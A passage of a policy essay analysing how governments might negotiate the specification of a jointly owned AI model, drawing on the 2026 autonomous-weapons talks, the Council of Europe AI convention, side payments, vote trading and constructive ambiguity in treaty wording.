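These refusals work by making the other members worse off, not by giving the refusing government an AI that behaves as it wants. They are therefore most credible when that government already has a tolerable AI at home. MacAskill suggests that threats against the United States might not need to be very credible, because his plan requires little of it. This is less reassuring for a partner that wants a root-level rule the US government dislikes.

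### How the balance could change

Open weights help weak states most. In the earlier example of three states with disagreement values of 0, 20 and 40, suppose a free model gives every state a disagreement value of at least 15. Under unanimity, the weakest state's expected share rises from 13.3 to 23.3, and the other two lose 5 each. Developers cannot remove this protection by recalling weights that people have already downloaded, but Chinese companies could stop publishing new ones, and the old ones would soon fall behind.

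A stockpile of chips also loses value quickly. MacAskill suggests that other democracies could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a stockpile equal to 10% of this year's sales would be only 4% of next year's.

The largest change would come if AI greatly sped up AI research. Epoch's four-month gap between open and closed models equaled 8 points on its index. If progress became three times as fast and the gap stayed at four months, the gap would equal 24 points. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which the first project to build AGI soon reaches superintelligence and could dominate every other country. Forethought says nobody knows how fast or concentrated such an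 advance would be, but it cannot rule this version out.

Other countries might still restrain the leader by threatening war or withholding parts for chip factories. Forethought thinks this is less likely to succeed against a group of countries that contains the whole chip supply chain. The Dutch and South Korean threats are therefore strongest before those countries join and before anyone gets far ahead. If their governments want particular clauses in the specification, they would be wise to ask for them in the founding treaty.

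### What joining does to a fallback

MacAskill's plan would have members ban frontier training runs outside the project. But the draft treaty requires approval and oversight only for runs above 10²⁷ operations, which is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4 and about 240 times that of DeepSeek-V3.2. A member could legally keep a respectable program under that limit, at least for a few years.

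However, the treaty lets the project change the limit. Such a change is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently lower the limit alone. A state that left and then trained above the limit without permission would lose its "good standing", and with it all AI-related trade with the members. It would also lose a member's right to buy frontier chips when it most needed them.

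These rules would bind the United States too, but it would lose less by leaving. Half the project's computing capacity would be on its territory, and the suggested contractors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American-owned. The partners' fallbacks would probably weaken faster than the American one, so a specification that began as a compromise could move closer to American preferences at each revision.

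The parties would have to replace the interim treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's partners gained from a similar promise because their technology improved while they waited. The partners in an AI project might reach the new talks with no working program and face a country that could run the AI without them.

A cautious government might therefore keep a reserve program as insurance, but the other members could not easily tell whether it was preparing to leave, and some would probably start their own. Each member would also become less willing to share its safety research, since a partner might soon be a competitor.

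Secrecy would increase the suspicion. Satellite images can reveal a site as large as Horinger, but chips spread among ordinary data centers are harder to count. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, and the difference between those figures is 16 times Horinger's capacity.

Members could instead let each state keep a declared reserve, made up of a set number of chips and an older model, both open to inspection. This would preserve some bargaining power for the smaller partners and give the others less reason to suspect a hidden program. Members would have to raise the number of chips regularly, because a reserve small enough to reassure everyone today would be nearly worthless as a threat within a few years.

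## How consensus has shaped recent texts on AI

In two recently concluded negotiations on AI, governments changed the wording to keep the support of reluctant states. In November 2026, the 128 parties to a weapons convention had to decide by consensus what to do about autonomous weapons. In 2024, the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI and human rights. The United States had no vote on that treaty and could only decline to sign it, but it still got much of what it wanted.

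### Autonomous weapons talks, 2013 to 2026

The parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) add a protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to ban or restrict. In 2013 they took up lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without human intervention. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, after which the parties set up a formal expert group. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, records that in 2023 they told the group to "consider and formulate", by consensus, elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature.

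The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS, opens with the understanding that no part of the text has reached consensus until every part has. A state that dislikes one paragraph can therefore withhold its agreement to all the others. The paragraph after this opening, which describes what an autonomous weapon is, begins with a phrase in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

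The experts adopted their final report on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. It asks states to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, to limit their targets, duration and area of operation, and to ensure that people can shut them down where feasible. The Red Cross complained that the experts had agreed on no specific prohibitions and had only confirmed general principles of existing law. The final report left out a widely supported ban on weapons whose behavior nobody can predict. These details come from *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an account of the official documents by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

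Meanwhile, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On October 29, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

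### What each side asked for

The November conference had to give the experts a new mandate, and several drafts had been proposed before it began. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The United States circulated its own plan on November 4.

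| Mandate | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | 2027 | 25 in one year | 25 |
| Schialer | A protocol | 2028 | 15 a year | 30 |
| United States | A nonbinding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year | 50 |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided status | 2028 | 10 a year | 20 |

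The American paper argued that states could revise a nonbinding text more easily as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The adopted mandate combines Schialer's proposed deadline with the United States' proposed yearly meeting time. This gives the experts 20 days of meetings in all, fewer than under any of the proposals.

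### How the wording changed

Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The talks continued informally to get around this, with observers such as the European Union excluded. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The table uses that account to trace the mandate's central phrase.

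| When | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft due by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", all in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and nonbinding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
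| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

On Thursday, the proposed alternative to "negotiate" was the verb from the 2023 mandate, which would have had the experts spend two more years repeating the work they had just finished. They ended up with a slightly stronger task than before. They must write an instrument instead of listing its elements, and their report must recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

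Russia reportedly refused both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. That may have been true or a tactic, since a delegate with no power to concede is hard to push. The United States objected to binding rules and to a short deadline, but gave way on the deadline.

News agencies and the official documents support most of Løvold's account. 日本時事新聞 found Schialer's proposal for a protocol by 2028 among the conference papers, and the adopted text uses "elaborate" where treaty supporters wanted "negotiate". A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), quotes a Friday draft about progressively developing further rules, which closely matches Løvold's version. It also describes Russia repeatedly taking the floor to raise objections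 and propose small amendments. But only Løvold gives the sequence of concessions during the night, and the official record does not name the states that objected.

That article's headline blames both Russia and the United States, but its text describes only Russia objecting to the last draft. Reuters also attributed the weaker outcome to Russian opposition, in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Løvold also calls the outcome nonbinding, which slightly overstates the case, since a diplomat who attended told Reuters that a protocol remained possible, and with a short mandate.

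### The other military powers

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules, as Russia and the United States did. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and nonbinding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. One of Friday night's drafts was close to the French position, but it did not last either.

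The nine founders in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan are divided in the same way. New Zealand cosponsored the most ambitious proposal in Geneva, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea resisted binding rules. Those four could block a decision under the plan's founders' test. A specification for a jointly owned AI would presumably need a clause on military use, and these governments would have the same disagreement over it.

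The campaign group Stop Killer Robots announced midway through the conference that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the convention, treaty supporters made up 77% of its parties, enough to win a two-thirds vote.

They could also threaten to leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as many governments did for landmines in 1997. Campaigners urged them to do this. But a treaty without Russia and the United States would have harmed those two countries very little, so the threat did not change their positions, and the majority gave way on Friday night. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, had said that the parties could not leave the table with empty hands.

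### The case for consensus

Japan, like Russia, has defended consensus. In 2024, it told the UN that rules on autonomous weapons would work only if every relevant state took part, including those with the most advanced technology, and that agreement among them was therefore essential. It asked for "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones. 日本時事新聞 finds this reasonable for a country in Japan's position. A protocol without North Korea, Russia, China and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

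Some negotiators insisted that the result was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process still worked, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, a fuller version of the same Associated Press story, reports that she urged governments to start work on Monday on the strongest instrument they could get.

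The convention's parties have also agreed on prohibitions by consensus. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them, and 111 states had accepted it by May 2026. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

One difficulty with the Japanese argument is that a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia did not need to block the talks to keep its weapons legal, because it could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then declined to sign. It probably expected that a protocol would put pressure on it anyway, or change what its customers and allies were willing to do. Consensus kept Russia in the talks, but it also stopped the other parties from starting to write rules for themselves.

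This result looks most like a lowest common denominator, one of the outcomes that the veto-player model predicts, though deadlock was close. The expert group had finished its work under the old mandate, so the process would end if the conference failed. Treaty supporters preferred almost any new mandate to that. Russia seems to have minded failure much less, so the text went only about as far as Russia would accept.

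A text tilted toward the most reluctant states is harder to rule out than it looks, because those states were also among the best able to do without an agreement. But neither Russia nor the United States had to threaten to leave the convention, since they could get this result by staying and objecting.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In 2022, a committee began work on its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the members in the negotiations. They could speak and propose wording, but only members could vote.

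The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. A draft the committee published in early 2023 treated public and private actors alike. The United States and some of its allies wanted the treaty to cover public bodies and let each government choose whether to extend it to companies. The European Commission opposed this, since companies build and run most AI systems.

Article 3 of the final text is a compromise that leans toward the American position. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's own principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time.

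This is still stronger than a pure opt-in, which would have let a government do nothing about companies. But other parties cannot easily tell whether a government's "appropriate measures" are enough. The convention also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and leaves out national defense altogether. These exceptions cover many of the uses that governments in a joint AI project would be most likely to disagree about.

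The concession attracted signatories. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention, the first legally binding international treaty devoted to AI, in May 2024. When it opened for signature that September, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the European Union, Norway, Iceland, Georgia, Moldova, Andorra and San Marino signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025.

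But signing does not bind a state to the convention's obligations. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and no one had ratified it a year after it opened for signature. The American signature looks especially fragile because it came from the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has been pulling out of Council of Europe bodies this year. The other negotiators may have permanently weakened the clause on companies to accommodate a state that never joins.

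The European Union loses little because it plans to carry out the convention through its AI Act, which already binds companies. The weaker clause matters more in countries that have no such law and could have used the treaty as a reason to pass one.

The United States had no vote, so a veto cannot explain its influence over Article 3. The members could have adopted a stronger text over its objections, but they softened the article because they wanted the country with the largest AI companies to join the treaty, and it could credibly stay out. This makes the convention a better example of an outside option shaping a text than anything that happened in Geneva. However, part of the softening might have happened without US pressure, because some members, reportedly including the United Kingdom, had their own doubts about covering companies, and the committee preferred to work by consensus.

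### How far this carries over to a joint AI

Both texts are promises about what governments will do, and a government can limit its promise. Seventeen CCW parties have not accepted the protocol on blinding lasers, and a party to the European convention can choose the lighter treatment for its companies. Members of a joint project could make similar exceptions for defaults that vary by country, but not for a top-level rule in the specification, because it would apply to every copy of the model.

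The texts can also stay vague for a long time without much trouble. "An instrument" might turn out to be a treaty or a set of nonbinding recommendations, and Russia and Brazil can each keep hoping for the one it prefers. Nobody has to train a model on the phrase in the meantime. A developer given an equally vague clause would have to choose a meaning before releasing the model.

Delay also affects states differently in the two cases, so the comparison may make a joint project's prospects look worse than they are. Two more years of talks suit a state that is already building autonomous weapons, because its own program continues during the talks. If the members of a joint project could not release their model without an agreed specification, delay would hurt even the states blocking agreement, since they would have paid for a system they couldn't use. Unless they had a good AI at home, they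 should then be more willing to settle than Russia was in Geneva.

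## Buying consent and trading clauses

Under unanimity, the member that wants the least change limits how far a text can go only if the others have nothing to offer that member. They can offer a side payment of money, access or another benefit in return for its consent. They can also offer a package deal, in which the member accepts a clause it dislikes to get one it wants. International negotiators have used both methods. But side payments can strengthen some objections, and traded clauses may contradict each other.

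### What a state's consent costs

Suppose three states consider a clause that lets the AI look for weaknesses in a power grid when the grid's owner asks. The clause is worth 10 to State A and 6 to State B. State C fears that attackers will pose as owners, and expects to lose 4. A and B together gain 16, so they can pay C any amount between 4 and 16 and leave all three better off. If the states split the overall gain of 12 equally, A pays 6, B pays 2, and C receives 8.

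The others can't easily check C's loss, so C has a reason to exaggerate it. If they believe C would lose 10, the gain seems to be only 6, and an equal split gives C a payment of 12. B can do the same by pretending that it would lose 2 from the clause.

| What the states claim | A's true gain | B's true gain | C's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tell the truth | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C claims to lose 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
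| C claims to lose 10 and B claims to lose 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the claims add up to −2, so the states drop a clause that was worth 12 to them.

Under majority rule, a state can buy the cheapest votes, but this creates other problems. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2010), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, model a committee whose members trade votes for money before a yes-or-no decision. In the equilibrium they construct, one member always ends up with enough votes to decide alone. If the committee is large enough, its members do worse on average than if they had voted without trading. Casella, Palfrey and Turban, in *Vote Trading with and without Party Leaders*, study two opposed groups whose members each know only how strongly they themselves feel. The minority wins too often when members trade in an open market, and too rarely when group leaders arrange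 the trades.

### Aid to Security Council members

Ten of the fifteen seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve two-year terms. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the American aid that developing countries received on and off the Council between 1946 and 2001. A seat raised a country's aid by an average of 59%. That would be roughly $16 million more a year for a country receiving the sample's average of about $26 million, in 1996 dollars.

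The increase depended on how much the votes mattered. Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. Members' aid rose by nearly 170% in the third of years with the most coverage and hardly changed in the third with the least. Countries campaign for a seat years ahead, so they couldn't have timed their terms to match a crisis. Aid also rose in the year a country was elected to the Council and fell back almost as soon as it left the Council. If a seat had merely drawn attention to a country's poverty, the aid should have lasted longer.

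In 2005, Tamura and Kunieda tested an early version of the study with different specifications and reached the same conclusions. Vreeland and Dreher (2014), in *The Political Economy of the United Nations Security Council*, also find that council membership makes financial favors more likely.

This is strong evidence that governments pay for influence over votes, but it doesn't show how far the payments changed any resolution. We can also infer little from it about the price of a veto, because the Council needs only nine votes and a sponsor can replace an expensive temporary member with a cheaper one. Kuziemko and Werker cite an estimate that each temporary member has less than 0.2% of the Council's voting power, against 19.6% for each permanent member. A state with a veto over an AI specification could charge far more.

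Sponsors can also punish states that refuse. The United States cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq. A poor member of a joint project might therefore accept a clause to protect the aid it already receives, and its consent would look voluntary.

### The ozone fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the best-known system of side payments of any treaty. Its Multilateral Fund helps developing countries meet their obligations. China and India stayed out at first and joined after governments agreed in 1990 to create the fund.

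The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, they agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that strongly warm the climate. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)). World production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons peaked in 2023 and fell the next year (the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026)). According to an Ozone Secretariat meeting report from July 2026, the parties had always reached consensus in the Protocol's 40 years, but a dispute over a committee seat was threatening to end that record.

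The fund was only one reason the Protocol succeeded. The Protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out costly, and manufacturers found substitutes. The fund also has a useful defense against countries exaggerating their costs. The parties refill it every three years based on an expert panel's report, as the Multilateral Fund explains. Experts can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, but they would find it much harder to put a price on a government's objection to an AI that criticizes its elections.

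The payers can also become less generous. In 2023, the parties agreed on just under $1 billion for three years, the largest sum ever (IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*). For 2027–2029 they agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The expert panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. The package is little more than half of the panel's lowest figure, though the Secretariat calls it adequate.

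A state that sold its consent to an AI clause for yearly payments would run a similar risk. Once developers had trained the model on the clause, the state would have less to withhold if the payments shrank. It could protect itself by insisting that the clause expire if the payments stopped.

### What a joint project could offer

MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan offers generous benefits to countries outside the project, but not in exchange for their consent to clauses. Forethought's draft treaty would reserve 10% of equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. If all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualified, each would get about 0.03% plus a share based on its population, and India would get about 1% in total. These countries could also trade in AI products and buy restricted access to the project's models, and the project's members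 would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty.

A country can remain in good standing without approving the specification, so the offer is best understood as benefits in exchange for giving up a national fallback project. Like the Montreal Protocol, it combines shared benefits with a trade ban on countries that refuse.

The plan has no fund to compensate a member that loses from a particular clause. Members get profits in proportion to what they invest, however they vote, and a benefit that everyone receives can't win one government's consent. The members would need to reserve something to offer in exchange for consent. Extra computing time would be a good candidate, as would data centers, since the treaty does not say which founders would host the half outside the United States. Equity would be awkward to trade because it carries votes. If the United States gave up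 two points of its 52% in exchange for consent, it would lose its simple majority.

### When money makes things worse

Some governments might refuse to consent at any price. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people react to payment for concessions on sacred values, which they would not trade for any material benefit. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All opposed the concessions, but only some ruled them out no matter how much their people would benefit. These "moral absolutists" made up 46% of the settlers and over half of the students.

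Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version had Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem in return for a state. The second also gave every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the third, there was no money, but Israel formally gave up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

Money softened opposition among people who were not absolutists, as the side-payment model predicts, but it increased anger and support for violence among absolutists. Symbolic concessions worked better. Across the experiments with students, they roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutists, although they did not make people more confident that the deal would succeed.

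The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as finding the same effect outside religion, with Iran's right to nuclear capability. If a public came to see its own frontier AI the same way, MacAskill's offer of equity for not building one could backfire.

It is uncertain how far this applies to governments, because the deals were hypothetical and officials may be more pragmatic than the public. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of American students, had suggested that many sacred values are "pseudosacred" and that people give them up when offered enough in return. But Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman and a retired Israeli general, who each wanted an apology or recognition from the other side before negotiating. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, also interviewed leaders to compare their answers with those of their constituents.

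For a clause about religion or national territory, the other states might do better to concede something they value themselves than to offer computer chips. A symbolic concession, such as an acknowledgment of one state's historic claims, would be safer in a separate political declaration than in the specification. It would be harmless in the preamble of most treaties, but in a specification it could teach the model to take a side.

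### Trading clauses

Package deals, also called logrolling, work when each state cares much more about its own clause than about the others'. The table shows three states' gains and losses from three clauses, compared with having none of them.

| Clause | State A | State B | State C | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help security teams find flaws in software | +6 | −2 | −2 | 1 of 3 |
| Never help identify the author of an anonymous post | −2 | +6 | −2 | 1 of 3 |
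| Always help a member's police in an emergency | −2 | −2 | +6 | 1 of 3 |
| All three together | +2 | +2 | +2 | 3 of 3 |

Each clause would fail alone, even under a simple majority. Together they pass unanimously.

Majority rule makes this package harder to sustain. A and B could pass only their own two clauses, which would give each of them 4 and leave C with −4. Under unanimity, C can block that, so any deal has to include something for everyone. Logrolling is one of the few ways a veto might lead to a longer text instead of a shorter one.

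States that trade votes on clauses decided one after another must trust each other, because a state that has already won can break its promise. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) describes laboratory experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy in which voters could return favors across successive votes. They cooperated only partly, and early proposals passed more often than later ones. When voters could choose, those whose proposals came first preferred separate votes to a single vote on the bundle. A state whose clause is last on the agenda should therefore insist on a single vote.

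### Trades that hurt everyone

Logrolling can also leave every participant worse off. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) gave an example with three voters and six proposals. If everyone votes honestly, all six pass by two votes to one, and each voter gains 2. But any two voters can do better by trading. For example, one proposal is worth 2 to B and −4 to C, and another is worth 2 to C and −4 to B. If B and C each help defeat the proposal the other opposes, both gain 2, while A, who wanted both proposals, loses 6. The other pairs can make the same trade, and if all three pairs do, each voter ends up 2 worse off than under honest voting.

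| After this trade | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every trade helps the two voters who make it, but all six proposals fail and every voter loses 2 overall. Riker and Brams concluded that occasional trading is probably beneficial but systematic trading can produce this paradox.

Uslaner and Davis extended the argument to unanimity in a 1975 paper with the same main title, *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. They found that the paradox survives, but the member who stays out of the trading benefits. Trades that would be good for the group are then not worthwhile for the individual traders. They expected real legislators to learn to overcome the problem where trading could help everyone.

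A final vote on the whole text removes the worst danger, because if every state can compare the complete package with the reversion point and veto it, none has to accept a loss. Casella and Macé also report a result by Casella and Palfrey that is more hopeful about trading itself. If groups of any size can trade, some sequence of trades always leads to a stable outcome in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But the states might not find that sequence, and Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient.

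They are more optimistic about rules that let each voter move its own votes between decisions. In a joint project, each government might get 20 votes to cast across ten clauses, and could put most of them on the two it cared about. It would not need to find a trading partner, though it could still lose on a clause it considered vital.

#### Who assembles the package

The drafter can exploit bundling too. In another example from Casella and Macé, based on work by Câmara and Eguia, each of three voters gains 3 from its own proposal and loses 2 from each of the others. Passing all three together would leave every voter worse off by 1, so nobody would vote for the package. But a drafter who wants them all can split each proposal in half and write three bills, each combining half of one voter's proposal with half of another's. Those two voters each gain 0.5 from the bill and pass it by majority.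 After all three bills pass, the proposals are fully in force and every voter is worse off by 1.

If an AI company wanted a more permissive model than its government owners did, it could try something similar with a long list of amendments. A unanimity rule would defeat this tactic, because the third voter loses 2 from each bill and would veto it.

#### The record in trade

The WTO package at the end of the Uruguay Round shows that logrolling can work on a large scale, though the exit threat behind it makes it hard to say how much the trades achieved by themselves.

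American tariff law is a less encouraging precedent. Riker and Brams cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who argued in 1935 that Congress had meant to help a few deserving industries but ended up protecting industries so indiscriminately that the policy no longer made sense.

### Packages that contradict themselves

A specification assembled by trading could become inconsistent in the same way. In the three-clause package above, B's clause forbids the AI from ever helping to identify the author of an anonymous post, while C's requires it always to help a member's police in an emergency. If a member's police ask who posted an anonymous bomb threat an hour ago, the AI cannot follow both clauses.

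The states could add an exception, but this might make the deal fail. If an exception for emergencies cut B's gain from its own clause from 6 to 3, B would lose 1 overall and vote no. If the states instead exempted anonymous posts from C's clause, C might refuse for the same reason. The package is acceptable partly because the two clauses contradict each other. B and C each value their own clause at the full 6 because each expects it to prevail in a conflict, and one of them must be wrong.

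A side payment might solve this. An emergency exception would also make B's clause less objectionable to A and C, so their loss from it might fall from 2 to 1. A and C would then gain 3 each. If each paid B 1, B would gain 1, A and C would gain 2 each, and the text would be consistent.

The states could also agree in advance which clause takes priority. OpenAI's default to inaction would settle the bomb threat in B's favor. Under such a rule, prohibitions would tend to override duties to help, so governments would phrase their demands as prohibitions. C would have to ask for a higher rank for its clause or a higher price for its vote.

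Delegates would probably miss many conflicts between clauses, because a package of 40 contains 780 pairs and some contradictions appear only in unusual situations. The project's engineers could test the complete draft on difficult cases before the final vote. States would then have to reopen some of their trades to fix the conflicts they found, so they would need to schedule the tests well before the deadline.

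## Vague and contradictory wording: treaty studies and tests on AI models

States that cannot agree on a clause, or cannot buy a reluctant government's consent, can choose words that each side reads differently. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a term usually credited to Henry Kissinger. It works in treaties partly because years can pass before anyone has to decide what the words mean, but a model's developer cannot wait that long.

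### How vague wording works between states

The standard example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, which the Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, five months after Israel captured the Sinai, the West Bank and other land in the Six-Day War. It calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and for all sides to end their claims of belligerency. The English text has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories", so Israel has argued that it may keep some of the land. Arab governments have read the phrase as covering all of it, and the French version fits their reading better. A draft that settled the point either way would probably not have passed unanimously.

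The parties could accept this wording because they could settle its meaning later, as Egypt and Israel did for the Sinai in their 1979 peace treaty. Until then, each government could act on its own reading. Some other treaties name a court or arbitrator to decide the meaning one dispute at a time and give reasons that the losing side can contest. Koremenos (2016), in *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, argues that imprecise language helps large, diverse groups of states agree on which human rights norms to write down, and that agreements should become more precise as the norms take hold.

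It is hard to test whether governments then act on the vague parts, because negotiators save vague language for the provisions they expect to find difficult. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) examines an agreement whose wording was close to accidental. The Paris Principles of 1991 describe how a country should design a national human rights institution, an independent body that monitors the government. Fifty people from 35 countries met for three days, and four of them wrote the text behind the scenes. The meeting adopted it without debate on the last day, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged in 1993. The text covered features typical of Latin American ombudsmen weakly or not at all, mainly because few such ombudsmen attended and the drafters knew little about them.

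Linos and Pegram coded 22 safeguards in the institutions of 107 countries. The Principles recommend eight of them firmly, mostly with the word "shall", and nine flexibly, often with "may". They don't mention the other five. Before the meeting, the firmly and flexibly worded safeguards were about equally common, and experts later rated them about equally hard to introduce. In institutions founded after the meeting, a firmly worded safeguard had a 74% chance of adoption, compared with 55% for one the Principles didn't mention. Flexibly worded safeguards were no more likely to be adopted than unmentioned ones.

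The table shows the estimated chance that an institution had a given safeguard.

| Type of state and wording | Founded before the meeting | Founded after it |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies, firm | 65% | 76% |
| Democracies, flexible | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states, firm | 65% | 81% |
| Authoritarian states, flexible | 64% | 44% |

The drop from 64% to 44% suggests that a vague clause can be worse than no clause. An authoritarian government could point to the firm items it had adopted and cut back on the rest. This comparison is more tentative than the one among newer institutions, since different countries founded institutions in each period. But politicians did use the text this way. In Good Authority, Linos and Pegram quote a Chilean minister who defended leaving out the power to hear individual complaints by saying that the Principles did not make it indispensable.

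A company under contract to several governments might do the same, putting its effort into the clauses that its owners can easily check.

### Why a model cannot leave the question open

Suppose State 2 wants the AI to help governments identify their critics, and State 9 wants it to refuse. Both sign a clause telling the AI to "assist legitimate police inquiries". State 2 thinks an inquiry is legitimate if local law allows it, but State 9 thinks an inquiry into political speech is never legitimate. A police force then asks the AI who runs an account that mocks the president. The AI could explain both readings to someone studying the clause, but to answer the police it has to either name the account's owner or refuse.

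A model's training determines how it handles vague or contradictory wording. In the original version of constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on written principles, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a principle drawn at random. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a randomly drawn principle, and developers train on those judgments. If two principles conflict, chance partly determines which one shapes a given example. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this process with American law and finds most of the law's safeguards missing. Nobody hears appeals, earlier rulings do not bind later ones, and the drafters leave no record of what they meant.

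Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a language model picks one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. They warn that the power to decide what a term means shifts from publicly accountable people to those who design and deploy the model, and that fixing a meaning can break up a coalition that held together because the term was open to different readings. In a joint project, this could happen shortly after the signing, when State 9 tests the model and finds that it follows State 2's reading.

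The people or models that compare answers during training also have wide latitude. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examined two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two AI answers. The researchers took 21 principles from an earlier public consultation and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favored. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. Where they did not conflict and at least one favored an answer, the human annotators chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems harsh, because nobody had told the annotators to apply those principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs.

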